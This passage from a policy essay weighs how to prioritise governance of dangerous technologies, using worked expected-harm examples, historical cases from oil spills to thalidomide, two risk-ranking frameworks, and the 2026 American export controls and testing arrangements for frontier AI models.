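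AI Impacts also notes that past technologies mostly carried risks that grew with the amount people built, so partial restraint still did some good. Whether that holds for AI depends on how dangerous each system is. Suppose ten developers could each build a system with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. If nine refuse, the total risk falls from 9.6 per cent to 1 per cent. If each system's chance is 50 per cent, nine refusals reduce the total risk only from 99.9 per cent to 50 per cent.

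## From incentives to governance priorities

Governments, charities and researchers have limited money and attention, so whether they should try to persuade nine developers out of ten to hold back depends on what else they could achieve with the same effort. They can't always prevent the most harm by focusing on the technology that is most likely to be built.

### Harm removed by a unit of effort

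Suppose two technologies are both feasible, and a catastrophe from either would cause a loss of 100. Technology A would sell well, so there is a 90 per cent chance that someone builds it. If built, it has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Technology B has no buyer, so there is only a 10 per cent chance that someone builds it, but if built it has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Multiplying the two probabilities by the loss gives an expected harm of 1.8 for A and 3 for B.

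A charity can afford one project. It could persuade the few potential funders of B to refuse, which would cut the chance that someone builds B to 3 per cent. Or it could develop a safeguard that cuts A's chance of catastrophe by a quarter.

| | A | A, if it is more dangerous | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone builds it | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe, if built | 2% | 10% | 30% |
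| Expected harm before the project | 1.8 | 9 | 3 |
| Expected harm after the project | 1.35 | 6.75 | 0.9 |
| Harm removed | 0.45 | 2.25 | 2.1 |

The charity should work on B, although someone is nine times as likely to build A as to build B. If A's chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent instead of 2, the safeguard would remove slightly more harm than the campaign, and the charity should work on A. The two projects would be equally good if A's chance of catastrophe were about 9.3 per cent.

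More market research on A would hardly help with this choice. Even if A were certain to be built, the safeguard would remove 0.5 instead of 0.45. The charity would learn more from engineers who could say whether A's chance of catastrophe is closer to 2 per cent or 10. The demand forecast matters a great deal for B. If the chance that someone builds B were 2 per cent and the campaign cut it by the same proportion, it would remove only 0.42, and the safeguard would be slightly better.

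The safeguard would remove more harm per pound than the campaign if it cost a fifth as much. The charity should also consider whether to change how people build a technology or reduce the chance that they build it. The campaign lowers B's chance of being built by seven percentage points, which removes 2.1 units of harm. Lowering A's chance by the same amount would remove only 0.14 units and would probably be much harder, because A has paying customers.

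### Tools for companies

A governance tool works only if it changes something the developer cares about. The threat of a lawsuit can ruin a company's business plan, but it does little to deter a defence ministry or a scientist who has few assets and wants to be first.

Liability makes a company treat harm to outsiders as a cost, at least up to the amount it can pay. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and the following year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. The act made shipowners strictly liable up to a limit and required them to show in advance that they could pay, which largely solves the judgment-proof problem for ordinary spills. Large tanker spills worldwide fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, a spill-response body funded by shipowners. But the number had already dropped below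 ten a year in the 1980s, and the act also required double hulls, so liability explains only part of the decline.

Insurance can compensate victims and give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required American nuclear plants to carry private insurance. Above that amount, all reactor owners now share the cost of an accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This system was enough for the worst accident in the American industry's history, Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. It would not be enough for another Fukushima, which the Japanese government estimated in 2016 would cost about $190 billion. The law also caps what the owners owe, which weakens their incentive to prevent accidents that large.

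A licence lets a regulator stop a product before it hurts anyone, which matters when the damage would be too large for any company to repay. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its seller supplied better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The American government counted 17 cases in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. Licensing worked well in this case, but regulators can be too cautious, as ethics boards were when they held up vaccine challenge trials.

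Large buyers can attach conditions to what they purchase. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers and orders for signs of danger. The rule, due to take effect in spring 2025, addressed the trade that had made the horsepox experiment possible and gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen. That May, the order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research also required officials to revise or replace the screening rule within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Even if it had taken full effect, the rule would not have covered purchases made with private money. Buyers can also use their conditions to weaken safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it demanded "any lawful use" of Claude.

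### Tools for states

No court can make a great power pay damages for a weapons programme, so policies aimed at states have to change what a weapon is worth to them. A treaty does this partly by reassuring each government that its rivals are holding back too. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and in 2025 only nine states had them. Alliances and the cost of the weapons also helped keep the number low. The treaty had the least effect on the governments that most wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

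Verification gives governments a better reason to trust a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, and by July 2023 they had confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes after joining in 2013, but investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Inspectors can confirm that declared weapons have been destroyed much more easily than they can find hidden ones. The NTI proposals for biological weapons therefore put as much weight on tracing attacks as on openness.

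Defences reduce a weapon's military utility even when a rival ignores every agreement, and they work best when the attacker cannot easily get around them. When German troops released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, the Allied soldiers had no gas masks. Within about a year and a half, British troops had masks that protected them well against chlorine. Germany then introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin as well as the lungs. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the war, about 1 per cent of military deaths, so masks and training took away much of its value without making it useless.

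### Tools for scientists

Scientists who work out of curiosity or ambition usually need grants and the respect of their colleagues. A funder can take away the grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. The National Institutes of Health withdrew some of his funding, and he resigned as head of his department. Other researchers could see what they might lose, but the penalty came after the experiment, and losing grants would have mattered little to someone with private money.

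Professional norms can take effect earlier because colleagues often know about an experiment before any official does. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked researchers to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety precautions in February 1975. The field was small and companies had hardly entered it, so few people lost money by waiting. A norm can be much weaker when one ambitious person is willing to defy it, as He Jiankui did when he created gene-edited babies.

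Rules for scientists also have to cover the right experiments. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises American policy for concentrating on pathogens and on knowledge that someone could directly misuse, and so overlooking dangers such as the combination of AI with biology and organisms that cause harm other than disease. Mirror bacteria are a good example, because the scientists who proposed them were not trying to create a pathogen or a weapon.

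### Two frameworks and their treatment of motive

Experts have published several methods for ranking dangerous technologies, and some leave out motive. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, edited *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), which proposes a method for deciding which dual-use technologies need attention first. Michael Moodie reviews it in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*.

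Tucker's contributors scored each technology high, medium or low on two sets of questions. To judge the risk, they asked how accessible the technology was, how easy it would be to misuse, how soon misuse could happen and how much harm it could do. To judge how well governments could control it, they considered its maturity, how many scientific disciplines it combined, whether it was mainly equipment or information, how fast it was advancing and how far it had spread internationally.

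This is close to the reasoning in the example of A and B, because a technology ranks higher if it is both dangerous and possible to influence. Of 14 current technologies, only chemical microprocessing devices scored high for both risk and ease of control, which made them the top priority. These miniature reactors let manufacturers control chemical reactions precisely. According to Sprinkle's review, *Innovation, Dual use, and Security* (2013), they were already becoming standard in the drug and plastics industries. They could also produce useful quantities of a chemical weapon in a very small space that remote sensors would not recognise as a chemical plant.

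Five other technologies came next, including viral genome synthesis and combinatorial chemistry, which produces large numbers of compounds for testing. A weapons programme would keep the compounds that drug companies usually discard as too toxic.

Tucker thought intent was crucial to whether anyone would misuse a technology, but he left it out of the scores. He argued that including it would require speculating about motives, especially terrorists', beyond what the evidence could support. He instead assumed that some potential users want to do harm. In Singer's terms, he set intent to one and ranked technologies by what people could do with them.

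Moodie objects that the assessment should include intent, even though intent is hard to judge. He cites one of the book's own case studies, about Amiton, an insecticide that became the basis of a nerve agent. A network of people in government and industry had to work to turn it into a weapon. If misuse takes that much deliberate work, an analyst should ask who would do it.

Assuming intent makes sense for an apocalyptic cult, but for governments it could put weapons that no army wants near the top of the list. Sprinkle thinks the technologies in the book are beyond a terrorist group's abilities without help from a state or a company. If so, the intentions of possible sponsors matter most, and the framework does not cover them.

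The US Defense Department later asked the National Academies for a way to judge how worrying new developments in biology were. The Academies' *A Proposed Framework for Identifying Potential Biodefense Vulnerabilities* noted that official reports at the time disagreed about the danger. The final version, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), uses four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable it is as a weapon, what a person or group would need to carry out an attack, and how well others could prevent or limit the harm. An appendix suggests detailed questions, such as how long a piece of DNA someone would have to make.

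The second of the four factors is close to military utility, because it covers delivery and how predictable the results would be. A weapon that armies would reject as uncontrollable should score lower on it. This makes the framework more informative than Tucker's about what a government might want. The factor about what an attacker would need covers capability in the form of expertise, money and organisation. None of the four factors is motive, so the framework does not assess whether any particular government has a reason to start.

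The committee ranked the re-creation of known dangerous viruses among its greatest concerns. Pandora Report's *NASEM Report* (2018) notes that using gene drives to alter the human genome was among its lowest concerns. A gene drive makes a genetic change spread faster than ordinary inheritance would, but in people it would still take many generations. Few attackers would wait that long, so assessing whether a weapon would be practical can reveal something about motive, even if the assessment doesn't cover motive.

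Both frameworks concentrate on deliberate attacks. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* contrasts this narrow view of dual use with a University of Maryland proposal that also covers accidents. An analyst who considers only attacks could rate mirror bacteria as a poor weapon and disregard them, although the main worry is that well-meaning scientists might make them.

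Moodie adds that the scores in Tucker's method depend on judgement, and that an equally expert group might produce a different list. He also finds little advice on which combination of laws and voluntary rules suits which technology. Three-level scores are also coarse. A cautious expert might call both 2 per cent and 10 per cent a "low" chance of catastrophe, even though the difference is enough to reverse the order of A and B.

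### American controls on frontier AI in 2026

In 2026 the American government tried to control a technology that companies were certain to keep building. On 2 June, after Anthropic warned in April about the hacking ability of its Mythos model, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence and protects military systems, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were covered. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

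To improve defences, the order also told officials to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws and distribute fixes. A model that is good at hacking is less dangerous if the flaws it would exploit have already been fixed. Fixing them also protects against foreign and criminal users, whether or not the developers of their models cooperate.

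Ten days later, on 12 June, the government imposed an export control directive on Anthropic that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version for the public. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

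The two sides disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the method used to find a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If so, removing Fable prevented little harm, because an attacker could use another model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. The government published no technical evidence that would let outsiders judge which side was right.

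On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose controls if the company did not keep these commitments (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The 18-day interruption gave officials influence over models that Anthropic had not yet released.

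OpenAI limited the 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though there was no formal order. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default. The administration approved a wide release on 8 July.

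*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the system as licensing in practice. A company that loses several weeks of sales whenever it displeases officials has a strong commercial reason to consult them first, whatever the order says about licences.

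Critics disagree about whether the government should compel AI developers more or less. One article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that a voluntary system cannot bind reckless developers, who most need to be bound. Another in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully require licences unless an existing or new statute allowed it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the government for using export law for a purpose it was not designed for, and for doing so only after the model was on sale. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind, with disclosure and court review, partly because a president could otherwise favour friendly companies.

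Outsiders still cannot judge how well the voluntary system works. Officials finished designing it in August, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that in October it was unclear even which models the system covers. The administration also declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

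Some gaps are visible anyway. The order's test concerns hacking, so the ability to help design a pathogen would not make a model qualify. The system also leaves out open models, including Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A developer that wanted to avoid government review could therefore have a reason to publish its model's weights, the form of release that officials find hardest to reverse. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

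The controls may also have given other governments a motive to build their own models. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. The United States tried to reduce the chance of catastrophe from two companies' models, but may have slightly raised the chance that others would build models it cannot control.

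### Popular technologies or unwanted ones

Developers of a technology with a large market can test their safeguards on real products and correct their mistakes. B does not exist, so nobody can test safeguards on it, and its 30 per cent chance of catastrophe is a guess. A developer with customers is also easier to influence, because regulators can find it, buyers can set conditions and it has revenue to lose. One safeguard in its product can protect against misuse by millions of users.

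A popular general-purpose technology may also make unwanted ones easier to build. Cuéllar and colleagues mention that AI might hasten the creation of mirror bacteria. If A is an AI system that could help a small team build B, a safeguard that prevents A from giving that help reduces the danger from both. The example would then understate the value of working on A.

A popular technology attracts safety researchers as well as customers, and its makers have their own reasons to fix some of its problems, so another researcher may add little. 80,000 Hours advises people to consider how neglected a problem is as well as how large and solvable it is. The dangers of an unwanted technology are usually neglected. They may also be easier to prevent, because few companies will lobby to keep the technology legal. A handful of funders may be able to stop it, as with mirror bacteria.

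Moodie makes a similar case for acting early on dual-use technologies in general. People are most uncertain about a technology at the beginning, which is also when they can most easily change its course. An early campaign is therefore more likely to be a mistake, but it will probably cost less.

Publicity is a more serious danger. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A public campaign against B could attract the rare person who wants a catastrophe. If the campaign cut the chance that someone builds B from 10 per cent to 3 but the attention pushed it back up to 10, the charity would have spent its money for nothing. Quiet approaches to funders carry less of this risk than public warnings, though funders may not take a danger seriously until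 scientists have debated it openly.

With a larger budget, the charity could work on both technologies, but it should usually start with the cheap refusals. Suppose a second campaign of the same size cut B's remaining risk by another 70 per cent. It would remove 0.63 of expected harm, more than the 0.45 that the safeguard for A would remove in the original example. Only 0.27 would then remain from B, so even a third campaign that made B impossible would achieve less than the safeguard.
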